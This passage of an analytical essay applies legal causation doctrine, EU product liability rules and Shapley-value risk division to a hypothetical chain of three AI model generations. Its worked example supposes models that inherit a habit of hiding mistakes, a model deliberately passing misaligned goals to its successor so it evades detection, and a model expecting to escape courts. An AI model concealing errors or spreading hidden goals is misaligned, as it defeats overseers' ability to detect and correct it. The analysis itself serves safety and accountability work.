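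Philosophers and computer scientists have raised many other objections to the Halpern–Pearl definitions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions. Halpern handles some hard cases by ruling out imagined situations that are less normal than what happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this leaves the bodyguard's case with no cause, when there is arguably one. It is also hard to know what is normal for a line of AI models, since few have existed. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

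### Decisions the account can support

The simple but-for calculation is most useful when a company can adopt only one safety measure. The company should then compare how much risk each measure would remove. In the worked example, preventing transmission from B to C removes 6.3 points, more than making any one generation's own training perfectly safe. Always stopping a misaligned C removes all 11.3 points, though it may be much harder. The six figures add up to 281%, but that doesn't matter here because the company isn't dividing up the risk.

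Adding the separate reductions gives the wrong total when the company plans two measures. Eliminating fresh misalignment in both A and C would lower the risk by 8.8 points, slightly more than the 8.35-point sum of the separate reductions, because it also prevents the catastrophes in which only those two faults were present. Eliminating both A's fault and its transmission to B would lower the risk by only 4.05 points, because without the fault there is nothing to transmit. The company should recalculate the tree for each combination it is considering.

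Explaining a catastrophe that has already happened calls for the more elaborate definitions. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke et al., 2021) distinguishes backward-looking analysis, which starts from an outcome that has occurred, from forward-looking analysis, which describes how much power each agent or event has to affect outcomes. It classes the Halpern–Pearl framework as backward-looking. If the records are good enough, the framework can help investigators find out which fault caused C and which would have caused it otherwise.

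The account is weaker as a basis for judging the companies involved. In an overdetermined catastrophe, the developers of A and C could each say truthfully that their own fault made no difference. Degrees of responsibility deal with this excuse, but they don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is an agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it thought possible before acting. In their example, a doctor's drug kills a patient with high blood pressure, and the degree of blame is 0 if the doctor didn't know about this side effect. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, and recalculate the blame from what a competent doctor would have believed.

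A developer who believed that filtering A's data made transmission impossible would have the same defence. Given that belief, the developer's degree of blame for C's catastrophe is 0. It is higher if judged against the experiments on subliminal learning, so a court would have to decide which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, though they regard both as necessary for moral judgement. Their measure also doesn't reduce A's share to account for B's developer missing a later chance to catch the fault.

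## Proximate cause and intervening acts

By the but-for test, A's fault is a cause of the catastrophe, but so are the invention of the microchip and the birth of the engineer who designed A's training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity, though few people would call either a cause of it. Courts therefore use a second test to decide which but-for causes can make someone liable, and they call the causes that pass proximate causes.

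The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gives a starker case in the encyclopedia's earlier entry, *Causation in the Law* (2005). A doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up to commit a murder. The victim would have lived if the doctor had been more careful, but the doctor isn't responsible for the death.

Lawyers disagree about what this second test measures. Some think it picks out the stronger causal connections. Others think judges decide who ought to pay and then describe that decision in terms of cause. The difference matters to anyone who uses the test to assign AI risk. For example, American courts once made a railway whose sparks burned down a town pay only for the first house that caught fire. Because they chose that rule to protect a new industry from ruin, it doesn't help an engineer stop fires from spreading.

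### Direct, foreseeable and within the risk

In 1921 the English Court of Appeal decided *Re Polemis*, a case about a ship that burned after workers let a plank fall into its hold and the plank struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the court made the company that had hired the ship pay, because the fire was a direct result of its workers' carelessness.

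Forty years later the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that approach in *The Wagon Mound*. Oil had leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour and drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal set it alight, and the wharf burned. The trial judge had found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore held that they were not liable for the fire, even if the leak had caused it directly.

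The directness and foreseeability approaches can give different answers about model A. A cause can be direct even through a long chain of events, as long as no intervening event of the wrong kind breaks the chain, so A's fault could be a direct cause of what model C did years later. Foreseeability depends on what A's developer could have expected when it trained A, and the experiments on subliminal learning have made it harder to call the transmission of traits between models unforeseeable.

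The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that by the time a court applies the foreseeability test, it has often already decided whether the harm was foreseeable. If A's developer was careless because it should have foreseen the harm, then the harm was foreseeable. The test adds something only when the harm that happened differs from the one that made the conduct careless, and lawyers have a better test for those cases, known as harm within the risk. The American Law Institute adopted it in the third *Restatement of Torts*, its summary of US law. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside the risk that made dropping it careless.

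Much then depends on how the court describes the risk. Honoré imagines somebody who wrongfully blocks a path, so that a walker has to go along a canal. If a passer-by pushes the walker in, it is unclear whether that is the same risk as falling in. A's habit of hiding mistakes raises the same difficulty. C's catastrophe is outside the risk if the court describes it as A concealing errors in its own work, but inside it if the court describes it as people relying on false reports from models with this habit. A regulator could settle this in advance by requiring developers to test any model before it trains another. The rule would be meant to prevent models from passing on such habits, so a developer who skipped the test could hardly call the result too remote.

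Some lawyers also think that causation fades with distance. In the worked example it does, mainly because the transmission rate is only 50%. At that rate, a misaligned model five steps before the harm raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, but at 90% it raises the risk by about 17 points. Just as a bomb buried for years can kill as surely as a new one, a fault that passes reliably from one model to the next can still do harm many steps later.

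### The act that breaks the chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of what interrupts a causal chain in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, drawing on court decisions and how people ordinarily talk about causes. On their view, only free, informed and voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences of natural events count as causes, and everything else is a background condition. These events also end causal chains, so if someone acts freely between an earlier act and the harm, the earlier act becomes a background condition.

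The encyclopedia illustrates this with a man who plants a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual rules the first man did not legally cause the death, although he foresaw exactly that harm. The foreseeability and harm-within-the-risk tests cannot explain that result, since the case satisfies both.

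Honoré defends the limit by arguing that it supports people's sense of themselves. If every necessary contribution counted equally, a student's success in an examination would belong as much to her parents, teachers and doctor as to her. Critics reply that the idea is too vague to decide hard cases. They also see no reason why the condition that best explains a harm should determine who pays for it.

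Among model generations, the easiest case is one where B passes on A's habit without knowing it. Suppose B writes training data for C that carries the habit in patterns nobody intended. B has made no choice about C's dispositions, so no intervening act breaks the causal chain back to A.

The law treats the choices of the people who used B to train C differently depending on how much they knew. Carelessness is usually not enough to break the chain of causation. If B's developer should have caught the habit but missed it, A's developer remains liable, and B's developer is liable too. If B's developer found the habit and used B to train C anyway, that might be reckless enough to relieve A's developer of liability.

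If B passes on the habit deliberately, B's act might break the causal chain between A and the harm. The encyclopedia gives seven conditions that a later human act must meet to do this in Anglo-American law. The table applies them to a B that understands its role in training and chooses to preserve A's habit in C.

| Condition for breaking the chain | B's deliberate transmission |
|---|---|
| Comes after the first act | Met |
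| Contributes significantly to the harm | Met, if C would not have had the habit otherwise |
| Independent of any motive the first actor supplied | Doubtful, if B's motive came from A |
| Highly culpable, usually intentional | Intentional in effect, but whether a model can be culpable is disputed |
| Under the actor's control, not a reflex | Arguably met |
| Free of threats, necessity or legal duty | Arguably met, if nobody instructed B to do it |
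| By a responsible agent | Not met under current law |

The condition about motive matters more than whether B acted deliberately. Someone who hires a killer stays responsible for the murder because he supplied the killer's reason for committing it. Similarly, if A's training data gave B a drive to preserve A's dispositions, B's deliberate act carries out a motive that came from A. B's greater capability would not make it an independent cause, and the causal chain would still run back to the fault in A.

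B's act is more likely to break the causal chain from A if B's motive did not come from A. Suppose B develops new misalignment and tries to pass its goals on to C. A's habit of hiding mistakes would help C avoid detection, so B makes sure that C learns it. A supplied the habit but not B's reason for passing it on, much as the man at the prison supplied the bomb. An investigator would therefore need to find out where B's motive came from, which is harder to establish than whether B acted on purpose.

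### Whether a model can act freely

Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, and the law has not extended the idea to machines. Honoré notes that an animal or a natural event can be a cause in law, but that only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will leave a gap. An AI agent asked to organise a poetry reading has to choose a venue and guests and deal with clashing dates, and no person makes or reviews most of those decisions. Arbel and his co-authors think it is simplest to say that the AI made them. They want the law to be able to impose consequences on AI agents directly, because the people responsible may be impossible to find, unable to pay, or unable to watch every step. If courts could punish only Wal-Mart for a murder by one of its employees, they argue, the law would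 miss the employee, who was best placed to prevent it.

Arbel and colleagues make a good argument for treating agents as decision-makers, but it doesn't show that agents' acts are free in Hart and Honoré's sense. The argument needs only the claim that agents change their behaviour when their incentives change, and it sets aside consciousness and personhood. Arbel and colleagues also trace an agent's goals to its training data, the rewards its developer chose, the instructions it received and its surroundings. A lawyer applying the condition about motive may see these as ways in which other people supplied the agent's reasons. The law treats adults as free even though their upbringing shaped their motives, but a developer, unlike a parent, can redo the training with different rewards.

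If only developers can be responsible, a court has to treat a model's deliberate act as something other than a free choice. It could treat the act as an event, which would break the causal chain only if it were freakish. A company that trains models with other models would struggle to argue that transmission between them was freakish. The court could instead treat the model like an employee, whose employer bears the risk of what the employee does at work. On either approach, B's intentions no longer matter much, and the causal chain runs between companies. If one company made A, B and C, it is liable for the whole catastrophe wherever the fault began.

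Assigning responsibility also requires telling one agent from another, which Arbel and colleagues show is hard. They distinguish thin identity, which connects an AI's act to some person, from thick identity, which picks out an AI agent by its stable and coherent goals. In their example of the twins Anna and Betty, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty if each twin cares only about herself. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent. They also compare an AI agent to a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, because an agent can receive new weights and instructions until it is unclear whether the original still exists.

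Applied to a line of models, thick identity could undermine the idea of an intervening act. If model B deliberately gives C the goals it inherited from A, the three may count as one continuing agent. B's act would then be a later step by the same agent, so it would not come between A and the harm. This extends the original argument for thick identity, and it depends on the goals surviving intact. In *AI 2027*, the goals change from one model to the next.

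Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and people own. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its legally valid acts would need a digital certificate. An A-corp could persist while its models changed, as an ordinary company does when its staff change, so a victim would not have to prove which generation was at fault. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to take precautions because paying damages would deprive them of resources they need. That seems plausible for fraud or a data breach, but it is much less plausible for a catastrophe whose damages exceed the A-corp's assets, or for a model that predicts it will escape the courts altogether.

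### Turning the rules into shares

An analyst can quantify the effect of a rule about intervening causes by applying it to the 1,130 catastrophes in the worked example. Two opposite rules give different results only for the 115 in which the faults of two or more generations were each enough to cause the catastrophe.

If fresh misalignment in a later generation supersedes earlier causes, C is responsible for the 500 catastrophes that its own fresh fault was sufficient to cause. B is responsible for the 225 in which its fault reached C and C had no fresh fault, and A for the 405 in which its fault was the only one. If responsibility instead stays with the earliest sufficient origin, A is responsible for 500, B for 200 and C for 430. Under a cruder rule, only the last link is responsible. Courts once applied such a rule when several attackers wounded the same victim in turn, counting only the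 last as the killer.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fresh misalignment supersedes earlier causes | 35.8% | 19.9% | 44.2% |
| Earliest sufficient origin keeps responsibility | 44.2% | 17.7% | 38.1% |
| Only the last link counts | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The top two rows match the splits from a binary decision diagram that starts with C or with A. Although the order in the diagram was a matter of convenience, here it represents a view about responsibility. Switching the order changes A's share by 8.4 percentage points, far less than counting only the last link does.

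Neither of these orderings follows current law exactly. When two culpable acts work together and each is enough to cause the harm, courts hold both actors liable. When one fault does the damage before the other can, only that fault counts as a cause. Investigators would have to find out which fault made C hide the failure, and training records might not show it. The superseding rule also stretches Hart and Honoré's idea. Fresh misalignment is usually an accident of training rather than anyone's free act, so it would have to qualify as an abnormal coincidence, and a fault that appears in one model out of ten is hardly abnormal.

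B's deliberate acts could change the figures much more. Under the superseding rule, if B deliberately passed on the fault for its own reasons in half of the 405 catastrophes attributed to A, A's share would fall from 35.8% to 17.9% and B's would rise to 37.8%. If B did so in all 405, A's share would be zero. If B's motives came from A, A's share would stay at 35.8%. The analyst's view of where B's motives came from therefore matters more than the order in which the faults arose.

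If only companies can bear responsibility, the figures for each company's models can be added together. Suppose one company made A and another made B and C. The first company's share is 35.8% under the superseding rule and 44.2% under the earliest-origin rule. Averaging over all the orders in which the faults could be counted would avoid choosing between these rules, but it would ignore any difference between a deliberate act and an accident.

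### Product liability for successive versions

Courts have not yet had to trace a fault through three generations of AI, but lawmakers have begun to write rules for software that changes over time. The most important of these rules is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

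Under the directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product even when supplied through the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury and damage to property or personal data.

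Each EU country has to pass its own law to carry out the directive. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished and five that had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

Several of the directive's rules bear on a line of models:

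- **Modified products.** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer, according to a summary by the European Parliament. If one company retrains another's model A into B, it therefore answers for B as if it had built it.
- **Updates.** DataGuidance notes that a substantial modification through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, makes the result count as newly supplied. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if it came from software under its control.
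- **Outside attackers.** A hacker who exploits a vulnerability does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The treatment of hackers clearly departs from Hart and Honoré. A hacker's attack is free and deliberate, but it doesn't relieve the manufacturer of liability. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer whose model gave C a dangerous habit might get little help from pointing to what someone else later did with it.

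Someone who modifies a product can defend themselves by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defense works for a car with new brakes and an old, faulty steering column, but it works badly for a neural network, because retraining can change parameters throughout the model and nobody can identify the part that contains the defect.

It is harder to say whether A's maker is liable. The maker of a defective component can be liable when the component goes into another product and makes it defective. If C's developer started from A's parameters, A looks like a component. If A only wrote C's training data, the case is weaker, because the directive does not count mere information, such as media content, as a product. If A only graded C's answers, A is more like factory equipment than a component. A victim could still try to sue A's maker for a defect in A itself,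 but a court would then have to decide whether the harm, which came through B and C, was too remote from that defect.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries may remove this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. A developer whose model carried a fault that was undetectable at the time could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. The defence will become harder to use as more research on transmission is published.

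A single line of models can fall under two regimes. If A went on the market before the change and C after it, the 1985 directive governs A and the new one governs C. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) expects the two directives to operate side by side for about ten years.

Beyond product liability, the law is less settled. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving such rules. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. That question matters for models like A, which a company may only ever use internally. According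 to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation. This should make it easier to connect C with the harm, but it would probably do little to show which generation the fault came from. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

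### Proximate cause as a guide to prevention

The best argument for using this account in safety work is that it identifies someone who could have acted in time to help. The people overseeing C know what C can do and what it is connected to, and always stopping a misaligned C would remove the entire 11.3% risk. A company that knows it will be held responsible for C has a strong reason to test C thoroughly.

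That reason can also extend to the developers of earlier models. If C's developer has to pay for all the harm, it will want evidence that A and B were sound before it uses them in C's training, and it can demand this in its contracts. Reed Smith already advises companies to review which of their suppliers is responsible for safety-related software updates. Holding C's developer liable could therefore improve A's training, provided that C's developer can inspect A and has enough money at stake to care.

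But where those conditions fail, if money were allocated only to the last cause in the chain, none would go to A, even though removing A's fault would cut the risk almost as much as removing C's. Accident inquiries, which aim to prevent a repetition, must also decide how far back to look.

Economists of law propose instead to put liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, whether or not that party caused it in any ordinary sense. Suppose that removing fresh misalignment from C costs ten times as much as removing it from A, because A is simpler and easier to examine. Fixing C would remove 4.3 points of risk and fixing A would remove 4.05, so A's developer would be the better target, although C is closer to the harm. The analyst has to estimate these costs separately, because neither the fault tree nor the law of proximate cause supplies them.

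The rule about intervening acts could also discourage companies from looking for faults. A developer that tests B, finds a fault inherited from A and carries on may take over responsibility from A's developer, whereas one that never tests B is merely careless and shares liability with A's developer. Courts can reduce the incentive not to test by treating a deliberate failure to test as recklessness, and regulators can remove much of it by making the test compulsory.

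Any kind of liability helps prevent a catastrophe by making developers fear having to pay for it afterwards. Once C's hidden failure has passed the point of no return, the damage may exceed everything its developer owns, and there may be no working court to order payment. A developer who expects that has less reason to fear a lawsuit than one whose product might injure a customer. A duty to test each model before it trains another avoids this problem, because a regulator can enforce it while A is still the newest model and nobody has been hurt.

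## Dividing the risk by marginal contribution

A cause's marginal contribution is the change in the probability of harm when an analyst adds that cause to a given set of others, so it depends on what the set already contains. Suppose the analyst starts the worked example with no generation able to develop fresh misalignment, then gives A its 40% chance of doing so. The risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 5%, so A adds 5 percentage points. If the analyst adds A last, after giving B and C their own chances, the risk rises from 7.25% to 11.3%, so A adds only 4.05 points. The other 0.95 points are catastrophes that fresh misalignment in B or C would have caused anyway.

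The but-for test in effect treats each generation as the last one added, which is why its shares total only 89.8% of the risk. Treating each generation as the first one added would give a total of 12.5 points, or 110.6%. To get exactly 11.3 points, the analyst has to add the generations in some order, and then needs either a reason for choosing that order or a way to avoid choosing one.

### The Shapley value

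In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Imagine that the players join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average the results over every possible order. For an analyst of risk, the players are causes and the earnings are the probability of harm. The Shapley value of cause *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

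where *n* is the number of causes, *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the causes in the set *S* can occur, |*S*| is the number of causes in that set, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in *S* come before *i*. With three generations it is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/3 when *i* comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second.

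The calculation needs the risk for each of the eight combinations of generations that could develop fresh misalignment, with the transmission rates and the chance of failing to stop C held fixed.

| Generations that can develop fresh misalignment | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A | 5% |
| B | 2.5% |
| C | 5% |
| A and B | 7% |
| A and C | 9.5% |
| B and C | 7.25% |
| A, B and C | 11.3% |

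A's value is therefore

1/3 × 5 + 1/6 × (7 − 2.5) + 1/6 × (9.5 − 5) + 1/3 × (11.3 − 7.25) = 4.52 points

The same steps give B 2.14 points and C 4.64. The three add up to 11.3, and their shares of the risk are 40.0%, 19.0% and 41.1%.

Shapley justified the formula by starting from conditions that a division ought to meet. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total, and a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
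- **Symmetry:** the shares depend only on what the players contribute, so swapping two players' names swaps their shares.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.

Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Linearity is the hardest of them to justify as a principle of fairness, but it is useful for risk because it lets the analyst divide the risk from each possible catastrophe separately and then add the results.

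### Splitting each catastrophe equally

If two faults were each enough to cause a catastrophe, whichever one the analyst adds first makes it happen, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets half. Three such faults get a third each, and if only one fault was sufficient, it gets the whole.

In the 10,000 histories, A gets all of the 405 catastrophes that only its fault was enough to cause, half of the 90 in which one other fault was also enough, and a third of the 5 in which all three were. The total is about 452 catastrophes, which matches the formula's 4.52 points, so counting histories is enough to work out the shares. The shares are almost identical to the average degrees of responsibility (40.0%, 19.0% and 41.2%). The two measures differ only in how they treat the five catastrophes in which all three faults were enough.

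Writing out the six orders shows where the earlier rules about intervening causes fit in.

| Order in which the analyst adds the faults | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (earliest sufficient origin keeps responsibility) | 5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| B, A, C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| B, C, A | 4.05 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| C, A, B | 4.5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| C, B, A (later fresh misalignment supersedes) | 4.05 | 2.25 | 5 |
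| Average | 4.52 | 2.14 | 4.64 |

The rules that favour the earliest and the latest origin correspond to two of the six orders, and the Shapley value averages the results of all six. Someone with a good legal or moral reason for one of the rules should use it. The average suits an analyst who has no such reason.

Legal scholars have proposed the same method for harms with several sufficient causes. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) start from a case in which two careless campers' fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. They argue that each camper contributed to the harm even though neither fire was necessary. They measure that contribution with the Shapley value, which gives each camper half. They also discuss three people who lean on a parked car at the same moment and wreck it, although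 none of them was necessary or could have done it alone. Each gets a third because their roles are symmetric.

### Assumptions about everyone else

Calculating *v*(*S*) requires deciding how the agents outside *S* behave. This was simple in the worked example because a generation outside the set had no chance of fresh misalignment, but it is harder when the agents make choices.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agents outside the set do whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction from different directions. When braking, the first fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. They crash unless at least one stops. In the case to be explained, neither brakes.

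Neither vehicle braked, which made a crash certain. If only the second had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. If both had braked, it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first vehicle's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first bears more because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The shares add up to 0.88, and Mu and Najib leave the other 0.12 unassigned because the snow would have caused that much risk even if both vehicles had braked.

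Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, seem to assume the reverse. They study agents who work together over many steps and do worse than they could have. For each group of agents, they ask how much better the result would have been if that group had taken its best course of action while the others acted as before.

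The Shapley values are the same whether the calculation starts with everyone behaving well and adds the actual behaviour agent by agent, or starts with the actual behaviour and corrects it agent by agent. Correcting the first vehicle alone would lower the chance of a crash by 0.8, correcting the second alone would lower it by 0.4, and correcting both would lower it by 0.88. Averaging each vehicle's contribution over the two orders again gives 0.64 for the first and 0.24 for the second.

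The choice matters to anyone who skips the averaging. The separate corrections add up to 1.2, although only 0.88 was avoidable. In a simulation with four agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that separate corrections assigned too much blame in total when any one agent could have fixed the result, and none when at least two agents had to change together. The Shapley value assigned the full amount every time.

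A more important question is what counts as good behaviour. The table of eight combinations assumed that a B with no fresh misalignment could still inherit A's fault. Suppose instead that each generation stands for the team that trained it, and that a team outside the set does everything possible to prevent harm, as in Mu and Najib's model. The model it trains then neither develops nor inherits a fault. A's team now adds to the risk only when both other teams are already in the set, because either one would otherwise block the fault. A's share falls from 40.0% to 11.9%, B's rises to 21.9%, and C's rises to 66.2%. The probabilities are unchanged, but the team that receives a fault is now responsible for letting it through. The Shapley value does not settle whether that team should bear this responsibility.

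### Objections to the Shapley value

The average includes orders in which the analyst adds C's fault before A's, although A always came first. In reliability engineering, a version of the Shapley value uses orders in which components can actually fail. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981), a report for the US nuclear regulator, discusses a measure that attributes a system's failure to the component whose failure finally brought it down. If nobody repairs the components and all are equally prone to fail, every order is equally likely and the measure equals the Shapley value.

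This equality fails when components can be repaired. If a system fails when its third component and at least one of the other two are broken, the third component's Shapley value is 2/3. In Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip's example with repairs, the third component's breakdown triggers half of the failures if breakdowns are rare, and almost all of them if the components are usually broken. AI developers also repair models, and they train them in a fixed order, so the Shapley value can't be defended here as a description of how faults arise.

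The Shapley value can still divide the risk reasonably, because the order of events already affects the risk of each combination. A's fault has to pass through two transmissions to reach C, and C's fault cannot reach A. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, treat successive injuries this way. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing a 60,000 euro loss, and a surgeon's mistake then adds 40,000. The mistake could not have happened without the accident, so the surgeon adds nothing if the analyst counts him first. The driver's Shapley value is 80,000 and the surgeon's is 20,000.

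A weighted version divides the 40,000 unequally. If a court thinks the surgeon is three times as much at fault as the driver, the surgeon pays 30,000. Ferey and Dehez show that the weighted version corresponds to the two steps in the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, which first divides damages by causation and then by responsibility. Unlike the plain average, weights could also distinguish a B that deliberately passed on A's fault from one that did so by accident.

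The boundaries between causes are a bigger problem. When a catastrophe needs several causes together, each gets an equal share, so splitting one of them in two gives it a larger total. Splitting a generation hardly matters if either half could have produced the fault alone. If A's pre-training and post-training each had a 22.5% chance of creating the fault, A would still have a 40% chance, and the two halves' combined value would be 4.54 points instead of 4.52.

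This shows up when the analyst divides the risk among all six events in the fault tree rather than among the three faults. A's fault now gets only 9.4% and C's 20.8%, because the risk from A's fault is split with two transmissions and the failure to stop C, while the risk from C's fault is split only with the failure to stop C. That failure gets 38.3%. The analyst could also describe it as two events that both have to occur, with the company's monitors missing the problem and its engineers then failing to shut C down in time. If the combined probability is still 0.5, the danger is the same, but the two events together get 54.6% and A's fault drops to 7.4%.

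An analyst can limit this by agreeing on the main causes in advance, dividing the risk among them, and then dividing each cause's share among its parts. The analyst still has to defend the list of main causes. The reduction in risk from preventing an event doesn't depend on the list in this way. Preventing either of the colleague's two events removes all 11.3 points, just as preventing the original one does.

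Finally, a fair division may reward the wrong behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

- The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Agents who contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent who never makes a difference gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a course of action that improves the result while the others stay the same.

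The Shapley value meets the first three and fails the last. In one experiment, an agent steered through a grid of hazards while a second agent could override its moves by accepting a penalty. The second agent planned around a prediction of the first agent's moves. It did best when the prediction was accurate, but the Shapley value did not assign it the least blame in that case. Similarly, B's developer could choose safety measures well suited to what A was really like and still receive more blame than if it had chosen badly.

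Triantafyllou and his co-authors suggest an alternative, average participation, which meets a weaker form of the last condition but leaves part of the shortfall unassigned. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to influence agents' behaviour, but it is less useful for dividing a bill that must be paid in full. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), for example, recommends the Shapley value for dividing compensation among companies that fixed prices. Ferey and Dehez likewise say they care more about fairness than incentives, and they look at damage after it has occurred, whereas a company deciding which model to examine next month is trying to prevent it.

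### Importance measures

Reliability engineers have long had their own importance measures for ranking the parts of a system. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip observed that several of these belong to the same mathematical family as the Shapley value, a connection they believed was new. Unlike the Shapley value, though, engineers use importance measures to decide which component deserves attention, and the results need not add up to any particular total.

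Rausand's *Component Importance* defines the three importance measures most relevant here. Let *Q* be the probability of the top event and *qᵢ* the probability of basic event *i*. Let *Q*(*i* certain) be the probability of the top event if *i* is sure to occur, and *Q*(*i* impossible) its probability if *i* can't occur.

- **Birnbaum's measure** = ∂*Q*/∂*qᵢ* = *Q*(*i* certain) − *Q*(*i* impossible). This is how fast the risk changes as the event becomes more or less likely.
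- **Fussell–Vesely** = the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing *i* is complete, given that the top event has happened.
- **Risk achievement worth** = *Q*(*i* certain) / *Q*. This is how many times higher the risk would be if the event were sure to occur.

The table gives all three for the worked example, along with the falls in risk already calculated for the but-for test.

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Fall in risk if prevented (points) |
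|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh misalignment in A | 0.101 | 44.2% | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| Fresh misalignment in B | 0.18 | 22.1% | 2.43 | 1.8 |
| Fresh misalignment in C | 0.43 | 44.2% | 4.42 | 4.3 |
| Transmission from A to B | 0.081 | 44.2% | 1.36 | 4.05 |
| Transmission from B to C | 0.126 | 61.9% | 1.56 | 6.3 |
| Failure to stop C | 0.226 | 100% | 2 | 11.3 |

The measures disagree about A and C. By Fussell–Vesely, the two faults are equally important, since each one's cut set is complete in 500 of the 1,130 catastrophes. By Birnbaum's measure, C's is more than four times as important, because taking a percentage point off C's chance of fresh misalignment lowers the risk by 0.43 points, compared with 0.10 for A's. But a fault's score on Birnbaum's measure doesn't depend on how likely that fault already is. A's chance is 40% and C's is only 10%, so preventing either fault completely would lower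 the risk by about the same amount.

Risk achievement worth is a guide to which safeguards a company should not relax. C's training goes wrong only 10% of the time. If the company stopped taking care and a fault became certain, the risk would rise from 11.3% to 50%. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommend risk achievement worth for identifying the features that matter most for keeping a plant as safe as it is, and a companion measure, risk reduction worth, for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk with the event prevented. It is 1.56 for A's fault, 1.61 for C's and 2.26 for the transmission from B to C.

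Politecnico di Milano's lecture *Importance Measures* (2025) similarly distinguishes components whose failure contributes a lot to the risk from components that do a lot to prevent it. According to the NRC letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), American nuclear engineers commonly use Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement worth, and different measures give different insights because they are defined differently. Even there, the measures don't settle how to classify each component, and a panel of experts makes the final decision.

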